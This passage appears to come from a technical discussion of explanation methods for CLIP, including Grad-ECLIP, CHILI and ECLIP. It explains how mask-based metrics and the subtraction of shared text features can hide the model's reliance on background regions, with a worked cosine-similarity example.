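Using a single attention head in Grad-ECLIP is the riskiest choice, because merging the heads removed context that the original twelve had shown. Drawing the map with one head and again with twelve at least shows when the two disagree.

Researchers who choose layers and settings by mIoU or mSC, which use object masks as the target, will favour methods that hide any dependence on the background, because showing it correctly lowers these scores. CHILI builds this preference into its weights, and ECLIP trains new projections with a mask that favours prominent objects. Reversing the raw map has a similar effect, since it darkens hot background regions whether or not they affected the similarity score.

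Subtracting features the texts share can hide CLIP's real reliance on the background when the other texts suit that background too. Suppose a lawn patch has a cosine of 0.21 with "dog", "sheep" and "cow". With equal weights, subtracting the average leaves a heat of zero, although the patch may have raised the score for "dog". If the other texts are instead "piano" and "lamp", with cosines of 0.12, the average is 0.15 and the patch keeps a heat of 0.06. The lawn's role in CLIP's score for "dog" is the same in both cases, but only the second map shows it.
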